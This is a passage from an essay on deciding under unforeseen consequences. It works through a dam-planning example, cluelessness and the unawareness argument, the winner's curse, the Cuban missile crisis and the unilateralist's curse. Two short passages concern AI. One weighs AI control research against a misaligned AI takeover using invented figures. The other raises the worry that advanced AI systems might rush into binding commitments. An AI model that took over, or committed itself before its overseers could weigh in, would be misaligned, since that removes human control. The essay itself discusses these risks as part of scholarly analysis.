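The arithmetic depends on the risk staying the same at every exposure. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 and people learned enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next, the total risk over any number of exposures would never exceed about 1 in 500. Avoiding an activity may also carry a risk of ruin. A civilisation that gave up new technology would still face the risk of asteroids and pandemics every year, and might have fewer ways to stop them. As with Weitzman's unlimited losses, the planner then has to ask which option makes ruin less likely. The argument makes D positive if acting could cause permanent harm that spreads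 and holding back could not.

### What holding back can cost

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 2000s that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that keeps a drug off the market until it is certainly safe may let patients die whom the drug would have saved. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to provide guidance only because people overlook some risks. They tend to notice risks that are easy to picture or that come from something new, and they trust nature too much. He does support narrower precautionary principles for catastrophes and irreversible harms.

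Golden rice shows the difficulty for Taleb's proposal. The rice is genetically modified to supply vitamin A, and the World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of this vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year. The Philippines approved the crop in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024. A ban protects against spreading harm that nobody has identified, but if the rice would have worked as intended, the ban also leaves some children blind. Preventing that blindness is part of the modelled gain, G. D would be negative only if the rice also had unforeseen benefits, or if leaving diets as they are had unforeseen harms.

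Crease makes a broader claim about D, that investigating how the world works is far safer than not investigating it. If that is right, people tend to underestimate what they lose by stopping research, because it might have revealed dangers or remedies that nobody knew to look for. Crease gives no record of cases to support this, and experiments have also produced unpleasant surprises, such as the Castle Bravo explosion.

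In the dam example, if d is the drought's share of the unforeseen cases, building costs more than waiting by

D = 54 − 78d.

D turns negative when d exceeds about 69%. If four in five surprises are droughts, D is about −8. That share might be right for a utility with short rainfall records, a changing climate and a treaty that stops its neighbour from diverting the river.

The world also changes when the planner does nothing. If demand for water grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and pipes and reservoirs decay in the meantime. The planner can model the changes she knows about. The changes she has missed are more likely to make D negative when conditions are changing quickly and the current arrangement was designed for earlier conditions.

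People may also prefer the current state of affairs simply because it is current, a tendency known as *status quo bias*. In a 1989 experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, students were given a coffee mug they could swap for a chocolate bar, and 89% kept the mug. Of the students who started with the chocolate, 90% kept it. In a third group, who could choose freely, 56% took the mug.

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* as a check for this bias. If somebody thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is about the best available, and she ought to explain why. For example, if the planner fears that a larger reservoir would have unforeseen costs, but would also object to draining part of the present one, she should be able to say why the present size is right.

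She may have a good explanation. Farms and fisheries may have adapted to the present level, so a change in either direction would harm them. Bostrom and Ord have a second test for such cases. In their example, a chemical in the water supply threatens to make everyone less intelligent, and doctors offset it with a permanent gene therapy. The chemical later disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they were originally unless someone prevents it. Few people would want to prevent it, which suggests that the higher level is better and that objections to raising intelligence in the first place came from bias or from the harm done by the change itself.

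The reversal test can cast doubt on a presumption in favour of the status quo, but it doesn't show that D is negative. Someone who defends the status quo can pass the test by giving a reason like Burke's, such as that a process has removed arrangements that worked badly. She fails if the present level is an accident and she has no such reason.

### Do unforeseen effects cancel out?

If a planner can't tell which option the unforeseen effects favour, she may treat those effects as equal across the options, so that D is zero. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who takes this view of the distant side effects of everyday actions. In his view, the chance of doing unexpected harm cancels the chance of doing more good than expected, so he goes back to the effects he can estimate.

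Such side effects can be enormous. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Hitler. Nobody could blame the bandit for failing to foresee this. But if an action is right only when its total consequences are best, it seems nobody ever knows whether an action is right. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*.

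Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of cluelessness in 2016. In *simple cluelessness*, for every way an action might lead to a distant disaster, there is a matching way that not acting might lead to an equally bad one. Helping someone across the road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive children and therefore who is born. That child may become a dictator or a great doctor, but the same is true if you walk past. The two possibilities match so closely that it is reasonable to treat them as equally likely.

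In *complex cluelessness*, we have some reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one option and different reasons to expect them to favour the other, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is giving money for mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population, and a larger population may help or harm later generations in several ways. The possible benefits and harms are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

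A dam produces both kinds of uncertainty. It changes whom the construction workers meet and marry, which the planner can ignore. It also makes water cheaper. Cheap water may attract businesses whose taxes pay for better protection against drought, or it may attract water-intensive crops and suburbs that leave the valley more exposed to drought. Hydrologists have described the second effect at other reservoirs. The planner has no reason to assume that the two effects are equally strong.

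D doesn't have to be exactly zero for her to ignore it. With G at 6 and a 15% chance that the model has failed, building now costs less than waiting as long as D is below 34. A rough balance is enough when the unforeseen effects are modest compared with the modelled gain, but if they are far larger than everything in the model, even a slight imbalance could outweigh G.

DiGiovanni rejects cancellation for decisions of that kind. He argues that not knowing the direction of the unforeseen effects is no reason to think they balance, and that if they did, the next discovery would upset the balance. Suppose the planner thinks that the remaining surprises favour neither option, and then learns that the neighbour may divert the river. This may be a sign that shared rivers hold other dangers for dam builders, or she may have found the worst danger first, and the rest are milder. To tell which, she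 would have to know how likely she was to think of each possibility, given what other possibilities exist.

This objection doesn't quite refute cancellation. A planner can treat the unknown as balanced now while expecting her next discovery to tip it one way or the other, just as she can give a tossed coin even odds while knowing that the odds will change once she sees how it landed. The objection has more force against someone who has already made discoveries, since she has to explain why they didn't upset the balance. In the comments, Robi Rahman replied that if the discoveries reveal a bias, people should correct for it and act. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in several directions and that the overall correction is ambiguous rather than zero.

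### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, whose conclusion Ben West's chess analogy was meant to answer, thinks that for some purposes D has no value at all, not even zero. He set out this view in a series of essays in 2025 and restated it in June 2026. It concerns *impartial altruism*, the aim of bringing about what is best for everyone, counting all consequences at every place and time. His argument has three premises:

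1. To be justified in preferring one action on impartial grounds, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would judge that action better.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds for expecting one action to come out better than another, worse, or equal.
3. People's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse, because of unawareness if nothing else.

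It follows that nobody is justified, on impartial grounds, in preferring any action to any other.

Under the first premise, we can't appeal to rules of thumb or to how good an action seems unless we have reason to believe that these track total consequences. Some critics object that people always have to choose something, so no two actions can be incomparable. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give someone an impartial reason for the choice. For example, a person who has to pick one of two unmarked doors has no reason to think the one she picks is better.

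The second premise has two parts. DiGiovanni denies that a person should give each action a single expected value, because many values would fit her evidence equally well and choosing one would be arbitrary. He also denies that she must always have a best guess about which action is better. DiGiovanni (2025), *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, represents her beliefs as a set of probability distributions and calls one action better only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. Decision theorists call this the *maximality rule*.

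Suppose the planner gives her model a 15% chance of failing and thinks the neighbour could account for anything between 20% and 80% of the failures. D is then between about −8 and 38. Building now is better than waiting by 6.4 at one end of that range, and waiting is better by 0.7 at the other, so under the maximality rule she can't say which is better. The options are not equal, because a small benefit to one side, such as a grant of 0.5 for building, would break a tie but would not settle this choice.

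The case for the third premise rests partly on how people come to think of possibilities. DiGiovanni points out that someone eager to act may think mainly of ways action would help, while someone averse to risk thinks mainly of dangers. What occurs to people also depends on their interests, reading and friends. The possibilities they know about are therefore a biased sample, and nobody knows the bias's strength or direction. These possibilities are also vague, as "misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers futures that differ greatly in value.

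DiGiovanni illustrates this with research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm that an AI system with the wrong goals could do. The research might prevent a takeover, but it might also make companies complacent or speed up the development of dangerous systems. In his example, it could lower the chance that such systems take over and colonise space by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1 point. He uses similar ranges for the other outcomes, so the research is better than doing nothing on some estimates and worse on others. He says he made up the numbers, and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

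Mogensen (2019) had raised similar doubts in *Maximal cluelessness*, arguing that many of the priorities effective altruists recommend conflict with apparently reasonable assumptions, including the maximality rule. (Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.) The indirect effects of these priorities matter enormously and are impossible to make out, so the rule seldom ranks one above another.

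### Replies from the 2026 competition

In August 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were DiGiovanni, Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, two of whom had published arguments for cluelessness. They awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld a separate prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds.

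The first prize went to Elliott Thornley, who accepted most of the framework and argued that it still ranks some actions. Suppose the planner knows that her model has failed but has no idea whether the surprise is the neighbour or the drought. Leaving aside the staged dam, she has three options. Building now will cost 70 if the surprise is the neighbour and 5 if it is the drought, waiting will cost 16 or 29 respectively, and buying water from a distant supplier will cost 27 in either case. Under the maximality rule, she can't say that buying is worse than building, because buying is cheaper if the neighbour is likely, or that it is worse than waiting, because buying is cheaper if drought is nearly certain.

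Yet buying is not the cheapest of the three at any probability. She could also roll a die, build if it shows a six and wait otherwise. This costs (70 + 5 × 16)/6 = 25 on average if the neighbour reacts, and (5 + 5 × 29)/6 = 25 in a drought. Rolling the die is therefore better than buying under every distribution. Thornley shows that whenever an option is best under none of the distributions, some random mixture of the others beats it under all of them. If so, people are justified in preferring some actions to others on impartial grounds, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is false as it stands.

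Thornley suggests choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one distribution and avoiding options that are best under none. In Aldred and Tremlett's account, Clifton called the argument really neat, but doubted that being best under one distribution is a strong reason to choose an action that may look terrible under another. He also questioned whether people can identify such actions in practice, and whether they have to prefer the random mixture. Once the die has landed, the planner must either build or wait, and she again cannot say that this is better than buying. Thornley's rule would also permit both building and waiting here, so it gives neither priority.

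Magnus Vinding shared second prize for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), which attacks the maximality rule. If an action's expected value lies somewhere between a tiny loss and a gain of a million, the rule gives no verdict. A scrap of evidence that turns the tiny loss into a tiny gain produces a definite preference. Vinding thinks that preferences should come in degrees instead. For an action compared with doing nothing, he suggests

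(lowest value + highest value)/(highest value − lowest value),

whenever the range includes zero. The result lies between −1 and 1. For the planner who couldn't compare building with waiting, the gain from building runs from −0.7 to 6.4, and the formula gives about 0.8, a fairly strong preference for building.

The formula treats the two ends of the range as equally important. Vinding offers it only as an example of a graded rule and admits better ones may exist. Clifton objected that when the method compares two actions by the midpoints of their ranges, adding the same background effects to both can reverse the ranking. DiGiovanni objected that he sees no reason, when judging total consequences, to think the upper end is further from zero than the lower end. Vinding replied that the arguments for some strategies, such as gaining knowledge and resources for later use, are stronger than the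 arguments against them. The planner can use the formula because she has some basis for saying that building could save 6.4 but lose only 0.7. The degree of preference is a guess if the ends of the range are guesses.

The other second prize went to an entrant writing as Impartial Partially, who defended a form of *bracketing*, or setting aside the consequences one is clueless about. In this version, a person asks how each option would affect each individual, ignores the individuals for whom she can't tell, and decides based on the rest. For example, she would count the utility's customers but ignore people who may be born in the valley in 300 years. DiGiovanni found the approach more plausible than before, but doubted that it would settle many choices. Giving money to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it is still unclear how to weigh one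 group against the other. Mogensen suspected that the results depend on how one decides who counts as the same person in different possible futures.

In his shortlisted story, *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), Jim Buhler questions the third premise by asking where understanding becomes too coarse. At the first station, nearly all the passengers agree that pressing a button certain to cause human extinction would be worse than leaving it alone. At later stations, they consider stopping a superintelligence that is trying to kill everyone, then stopping a group of bioengineers, and then persuading the American government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The case for intervening gets weaker at each station. Stopping an attack might keep humanity from learning how to prevent later ones, just as putting out small forest fires can make later fires worse. Buhler argues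 that DiGiovanni has to show why judgement must fail before the first realistic choice, without claiming to have found one that people can judge impartially.

Other critics think that an argument that reaches this conclusion must be flawed. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a blog post, compares cluelessness with radical scepticism about the external world. Someone who gave up every belief she couldn't prove to a sceptic's satisfaction would have hardly any beliefs left. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can directly perceive which action has the best total consequences, so an intuition about this is only as good as the beliefs about consequences behind it, and those are weak.

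### Does cluelessness favour restraint?

Doing nothing is also an action with consequences for all time, so the unawareness argument is not a reason to prefer it. If the third premise is true of every pair of actions, it is true of building and waiting, and neither is better on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni says that someone who thinks a cautious step, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer, avoids the problem should take that step. He doubts that it does, because leaving matters to the future has side effects that are just as hard to judge.

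DiGiovanni also does not conclude that nothing matters, because honesty and compassion can still guide a person who is clueless about total consequences. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), by Toby Crisford, discusses the natural reply that people may as well assume the argument is wrong, since they have nothing to lose if it is right. As Crisford explains, DiGiovanni answers that they do have something to lose. If the argument is right, they should act on reasons such as honesty and compassion, which may favor a different choice.

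DiGiovanni also exempts ordinary planning, because he thinks people can trust their comparisons when they understand the mechanisms that determine the results and have often succeeded in similar situations. A water utility that counts the costs to itself and its customers over 50 years may roughly meet both conditions. It knows how reservoirs fill, and it can study other dams on shared rivers. The two conditions also limit how much a surprise could cost, whereas a judgement about all consequences for all time has no such limit.

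With such limits, the planner can sometimes rank her options even if she has no idea which surprise to expect. The staged dam costs 3 less than waiting if the model is right and at most 14 more if it has failed. Its expected cost is therefore lower than that of waiting as long as the chance of failure is below 3/17, or about 18%, regardless of how that chance is split between the neighbour and the drought. At a 15% chance of failure, the planner can say that building in stages is better than waiting, even though she can't say whether building now is.

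## What if the blind spot concerns other agents?

Whether a drought comes doesn't depend on whether the utility builds its dam, but the authority upstream watches what the utility does before choosing its own next step. It can also hide its plans and exploit anything it notices that the utility's planner has overlooked. Its behaviour may even depend on how it expects her to handle her own doubts. A planner who treats other people's behaviour like the weather can therefore get both q and D wrong.

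### Buying from someone who knows more

In *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) studied a takeover in which the owner knows more than the bidder. The firm is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, who knows the exact value. The bidder knows only that every value in that range is equally likely and that the firm is worth 50% more to her than to the owner. She makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least what the firm is worth to him.

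Suppose she offers b. The owner accepts only if the firm is worth b or less to him, so when he accepts, it is worth b/2 to him on average. It is then worth 1.5 × b/2 = 3b/4 to her on average, but she pays b, so she loses b/4. This holds for every offer up to 100, and she loses even more if she offers above 100, so her best offer is zero.

An offer of 60 loses the bidder 15 on average, because the owner will turn it down whenever the firm is worth more than that to him. When he accepts, the firm is worth 30 on average to him and 45 to her. Most people expect her to make a profit of 15 instead, because they use the firm's average value across all cases, which is 50 to the owner and therefore 75 to the bidder.

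*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports that over 90% of people who tried the problem offered more than zero, and most offered between 50 and 75. Playing for real money lowered the offers only a little. In a later experiment, 69 MBA students played 20 rounds and saw the result of each. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose over the last few rounds.

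A bidder should sometimes make an offer even when the other side knows more. If the firm were worth two and a half times as much to her as to the owner, she would gain b/4 on average from each accepted offer instead of losing b/4, and she should offer the full 100. The owner's knowledge reduces her expected gain from a deal, and whether any gain remains depends on how much more the firm is worth to her than to the owner.

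The experiment takes its name from auctions. When several oil companies bid for the same drilling site, the one with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. Thaler cites a study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico from 1954 to 1969, of which 62% were dry and only 22% were profitable. A second team used different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices and concluded that companies had made money overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids.

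People make the takeover mistake even when there is no owner to think about. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested whether the mistake comes from failing to think about the owner by removing him. Each participant named a bid and then turned over one of 100 cards numbered from 0 to 99. If the bid was at least as high as the card, the participant paid the bid and received one and a half times the number on the card. The arithmetic was the same as before, yet average bids still ranged from 29 to 39, depending on the version. Fuller instructions with more examples helped, but at least about 60% of bids were still above zero.

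Charness and Levin then simplified the task so that each card was worth either 0 or 99. Bidding 99 gives an even chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99, yet many people did it. When other participants saw the same choices written out as lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities, about 80% chose correctly. So the main difficulty seems to be working out what a future event, such as an accepted offer, would imply about the item's value. A planner can work this out on paper before making an offer. If the owner of a valley has drilled test wells and quickly agrees to the utility's price for a reservoir site, she should ask what he might have found.

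### Rivals who are planning too

Zajac and Bazerman (1991) argue in *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis* that managers typically overlook how competitors' decisions depend on the managers' own decisions and on circumstances. They suggest that these blind spots may explain why industries build too much capacity, why new businesses fail and why companies pay too much for acquisitions.

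Suppose demand for cement will support one new factory, and four firms notice. Each firm's forecast of demand is correct, and each one builds. The industry ends up with three factories too many because no firm planned for the other three to build. Better data on demand would make this worse, since more firms would see the opportunity.

A firm can also see a reaction from a rival that hasn't happened. *Perceiving Competitive Reactions* calls this a false positive and compares it with a false negative, where the firm misses a rival's reaction. Acting on a false positive may only waste resources but, unlike a precaution against drought, it can also provoke a rival that had no hostile plans. If the utility wrongly suspects its neighbour and asks a court to block any diversion in advance, the neighbour may start to consider one.

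### Cuba in 1962 and Israel in 1973

In October 1962, American reconnaissance photographs showed that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. According to NGA's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an account by the US agency that analyses satellite and aerial images, the prevailing view had been that the Soviets wouldn't risk escalation there. Raymond Garthoff, who worked at the State Department during the crisis, blames the failure to predict the missiles on a lack of "estimative empathy", meaning that American analysts didn't appreciate how strongly the Soviets wanted to defend Cuba and deter an attack.

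On 27 October, the heads of the armed services proposed air strikes and an invasion. President Kennedy kept to a naval blockade and negotiations, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Some generals doubted him and kept pressing for an invasion. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a collection of declassified documents, includes a memorandum of 2 November in which General Maxwell Taylor told Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible", provided nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. Even without such weapons, the military expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days.

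Soviet forces on the island had nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, and the United States never identified them. They included cruise missiles 15 miles from the American base at Guantanamo. Taylor had at least considered the possibility, because analysts had photographed a launcher that could fire such weapons. But he wrote that there was "no experience factor upon which to base an estimate of casualties" if either side used them. In the terms of the dam example, his table had a column for nuclear weapons, but he could not estimate the costs that belonged in it.

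The weapons stayed in Cuba for another month. Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*, dates their departure to 1 December. American policymakers learned only in 1992 that the warheads had been there, after former opponents began meeting at a series of conferences described in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*.

An invasion would have put American troops within reach of tactical weapons they didn't know about, so D was positive and restraint was the wiser choice. Kennedy chose restraint without knowing about those weapons, while still putting heavy pressure on Khrushchev with the blockade. In recollections published by the Arms Control Association, a participant wrote, "We were lucky, but not only lucky", and credited the way Kennedy had directed his advisers.

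Eleven years later, Israel misjudged an opponent and made the mistake of not acting. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the Concept". But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had chosen a more limited war. His army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles, so it didn't need the long-range weapons that Israel was watching for.

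In 1973, Egypt disguised its preparations to attack Israel as an exercise, and it had held many before. Israel had also raised its readiness that spring, at some expense, and no attack had followed, so each new warning seemed to have a harmless explanation. Israel depended on reservists who needed a day or two to reach the front, but its leaders ordered a full mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. Israel pushed both armies back, but it lost more than 2,500 soldiers.

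In both cases, analysts had underestimated what an opponent would risk. The action open to Kennedy exposed his forces to whatever the opponent had hidden, whereas Israel could have protected itself by calling up reservists. A call-up costs money and disrupts the economy, but a government can send reservists home again. Calling them up early could also have alarmed Egypt and Syria, and Israel's leaders worried about seeming to start a war. These risks were real but small compared with the danger of meeting the attack unprepared.

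### A game that one player sees only in part

Game theory usually assumes that every player knows the whole game, including every move that anyone can make. In a *game with unawareness*, each player has her own version of the game, which may lack moves or types of opponent that appear in another player's version.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* gives an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who can predict perfectly how she will respond. He moves first, and she sees his move before choosing. A normal opponent drives on if he predicts that this will make her swerve, and swerves if he predicts that she will drive on regardless. A "crazy" opponent always drives on. The table gives Alice's costs.

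| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 0 | 10 |
| Swerve if he drives on | 1 | 1 |

If Alice knows about both types of opponent, the general rule applies again. Always driving on saves her 1 against a normal opponent and costs her 9 more against a crazy one, so she breaks even when the chance that her opponent is crazy is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Suppose it has never occurred to her that an opponent might be crazy. Her version of the game has only the first column, so she plans to always drive on and expects to lose nothing. She is right if her opponent is normal. If he is crazy, she sees his car keep coming, which her version of the game had ruled out, and realises that he may be crazy. She then has to decide whether to keep to her plan.

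Alice is *updateless*, which means she chooses a policy in advance and follows it even when breaking it would be better for her at that moment. This lets her benefit from opponents who can predict her. But if she overlooked a possibility when she chose her policy, the policy may be bad. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to the policy even after discovering the possibility, while an *open-minded* agent asks what probability she should have assigned to it at the start, had she thought of it, and switches to the policy that would then have been best, as far as her past moves allow.

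Suppose Alice decides that she should have given crazy opponents a 20% chance. Always driving on would have cost her 2 on average and swerving would have cost 1, so she swerves. But a normal opponent can predict this and deliberately drive on to make her think of crazy drivers. She then loses 1 by giving way to someone who would otherwise have swerved. To avoid this, she would have to drive on regardless of what she learned, at an average cost of 2.

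The Center shows that no policy can guarantee, in every game of this kind, that an agent whose awareness grows will be both optimal in advance, by the standards of what she now knows, and safe from opponents who exploit her discoveries. The two goals conflict here only because the new possibility deserves a probability above 10%. Below that, driving on would serve both goals. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get, so she couldn't use it to tell whether the probability is above 10%.

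The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers the optimal policy, even though opponents can sometimes exploit it. This seems right for Alice, who accepts a sure loss of 1 to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing 10. She might still prefer to be closed-minded in some cases, for example if other agents take a simple policy more seriously because they find it easier to predict. The Center is concerned that advanced AI systems might rush to make binding commitments before their rivals do, and so commit before they have thought of everything that matters.

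The utility could meet the same problem. Suppose the planner has never considered that the neighbour might divert the river, and the neighbour then hints at it in a letter. If the utility gives up dams whenever it receives such hints, a neighbour who would never divert the river can stop a dam by sending a letter. On the original figures, the utility should give way only if more than 10% of neighbours in that position would carry out the threat, which means it will sometimes give in to a bluff. Before she changes her table, the planner should ask whether a bluffing neighbour would have sent the same letter.

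### Beliefs that nobody's choices test

Alice found her mistake because her opponent did something she had thought impossible. Often a mistaken player gets no such surprise. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player makes the best choice given her beliefs about the others, and nothing she observes after making it contradicts those beliefs. Her beliefs may still be wrong about what the others would do if she chose differently. Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed it independently in 1993.

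A utility that always waits, and so never learns how its neighbour would react to a dam, can be in such an equilibrium. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the neighbour would divert the river, when in fact the neighbour never would. The utility expects building to cost 40 on average, so it waits at a cost of 16, and pays 6 more than it needs to each time it faces the decision. If it had made the opposite mistake and trusted a hostile neighbour, it would have built the dam and learned that the neighbour was hostile.

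Wrong beliefs can also keep people doing too much. A country may maintain a large army because it thinks its neighbour would otherwise invade, and every peaceful year fits that belief whether or not it is true. Every quiet year Israel had before 1973 was equally consistent with the Concept and with an Egypt that was preparing a different kind of war. The important question in all these cases is whether the planner's choice would produce evidence against her belief if it were false.

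Formenti extends self-confirming equilibrium to players who suspect that all their models of the other players may be wrong. The players belong to large, anonymous populations and play the same game repeatedly, seeing only part of what their opponents do. Each player has a set of models that her observations can't rule out, and guards against possibilities outside the set with a penalty like the one that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use. This doubt doesn't remove the trap, because an agent who fears an untested option still has a reason not to try it.

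Formenti proves that more informative feedback reduces the set of actions that can persist in equilibrium. Making players more averse to uncertainty, however, can add some equilibria and remove others, unless further assumptions hold. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's choice is best given what the others actually do, so under the standard theory nobody learns anything that would make her change. Formenti finds that some of these equilibria fail in his theory, because a player may have exactly the right probabilities for her opponents' moves but distrust them and prefer another action. Like the decision theory it builds on, his theory doesn't cover a move that nobody has thought of.

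A small first stage would give the utility some feedback, but a test of another agent is less reliable than a test of soil. The neighbour might tolerate a small dam and react only to a large one, or stay quiet during the test because it knows the utility is watching. The utility can learn more by asking what the neighbour would gain from diverting the river at each stage.

### One optimist is enough

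Other agents can also cause trouble when they all want the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone, and any one of them can start a project alone. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic member favours it. If N members judge independently and each has a probability p of wrongly favouring a harmful project, the chance that somebody starts it is

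1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five members each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and one member's error is enough for the group to get it wrong, the chance of that happening is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, even if nobody in the group is reckless or selfish.

One example from Bostrom and colleagues is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have released rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

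Just as the bidder in the takeover problem should ask what the firm is worth if the owner accepts, a member of the group should ask what the project is worth if everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make her in a simple case, where projects are worth zero on average and both the true values and the errors in judging them have a standard deviation of 1. Someone who decides alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

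To use these thresholds, members need to know how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be. Voting requires less knowledge and works about as well in the model. So does letting one person decide, even if the group chooses that person by an arbitrary trait such as height. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

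The 41% figure depends on the members' errors being independent, as the red-team estimate did. If all five rely on the same faulty report, they will be right or wrong together, and the figure falls towards 10%. But a vote doesn't help in that case either, because it can't reveal an upstream neighbour that none of the five councils has heard of.

The curse also applies when any member of a group can block a project. If a dam needs the consent of five councils, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a good one, at least one council will block a good dam 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the veto in the UN Security Council. A council that can block a project alone should therefore be slower to object, just as one that can build alone should be slower to build.

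Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their contemporaries. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn problem and gave the press secret papers on the Vietnam War, though most people with access to those papers would presumably have voted against doing so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, builds on this objection to defend unilateral action. Neither side has a proper count of cases, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may be more memorable than the failures. They add that if people were once far too deferential, the curse may have done good by pushing them the other way. Scientists today, they say, may need the warning more because they win prizes for being first.

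### When others expect the caution

Brainard's formula seems to give a central bank that wants to stabilise inflation a good reason to do less when it isn't sure how strongly interest rates will work. In March 2019, Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, explained a decision by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) shows how such caution can go wrong when the public expects it.

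Suppose a shock pushes inflation 1 percentage point below the bank's target. Cutting the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting expected inflation) by 1 point is equally likely to raise inflation by 2 points or not at all, so it raises inflation by 1 point on average. Under Brainard's formula, the bank cuts the real rate by only 0.5 points and accepts that inflation will be 0.5 points below target on average.

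But inflation also depends on what people expect, because firms and workers set prices and wages in advance. If they foresee that inflation will be 0.5 points too low, they raise prices and wages by less, and the gap becomes 1.5 points. The bank again closes half of it, which leaves inflation 0.75 points too low. People foresee that as well, and the gap keeps widening until it settles at 2 points. The bank then cuts the real rate by 1 point, as much as if it had ignored its doubts, and inflation is still 1 point below target.

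A bank that everyone knew would ignore its doubts would make the same cut in the real interest rate, with no more uncertainty about the effect, and would hit the inflation target on average. The cautious bank ends up with lower inflation without making a smaller cut. It must also lower its published rate further, because lower expected inflation raises the real rate. In the example, it has to cut the published rate by 2 points to lower the real rate by 1. It may therefore become unable to cut any further and have to use less familiar tools, whose effects are even more uncertain.

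The full reversal happens in the simplest version of the model, and only after shocks that people foresee. If the public takes time to notice, the bank can do less at first but has to catch up as expectations fall. If nobody foresees a shock, expectations don't have time to move, and Brainard's advice still holds. Dupraz and colleagues conclude that society would do better to appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than the public does, even though that banker will react too strongly to unforeseen shocks.

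The bank takes expectations as given each time it decides, although its own habits have shaped them. A utility can make the same mistake. If farmers expect it to keep putting off the dam, they will drill their own wells and the water table will fall. The utility may then have to build the full dam anyway, with less groundwater to rely on in a drought.
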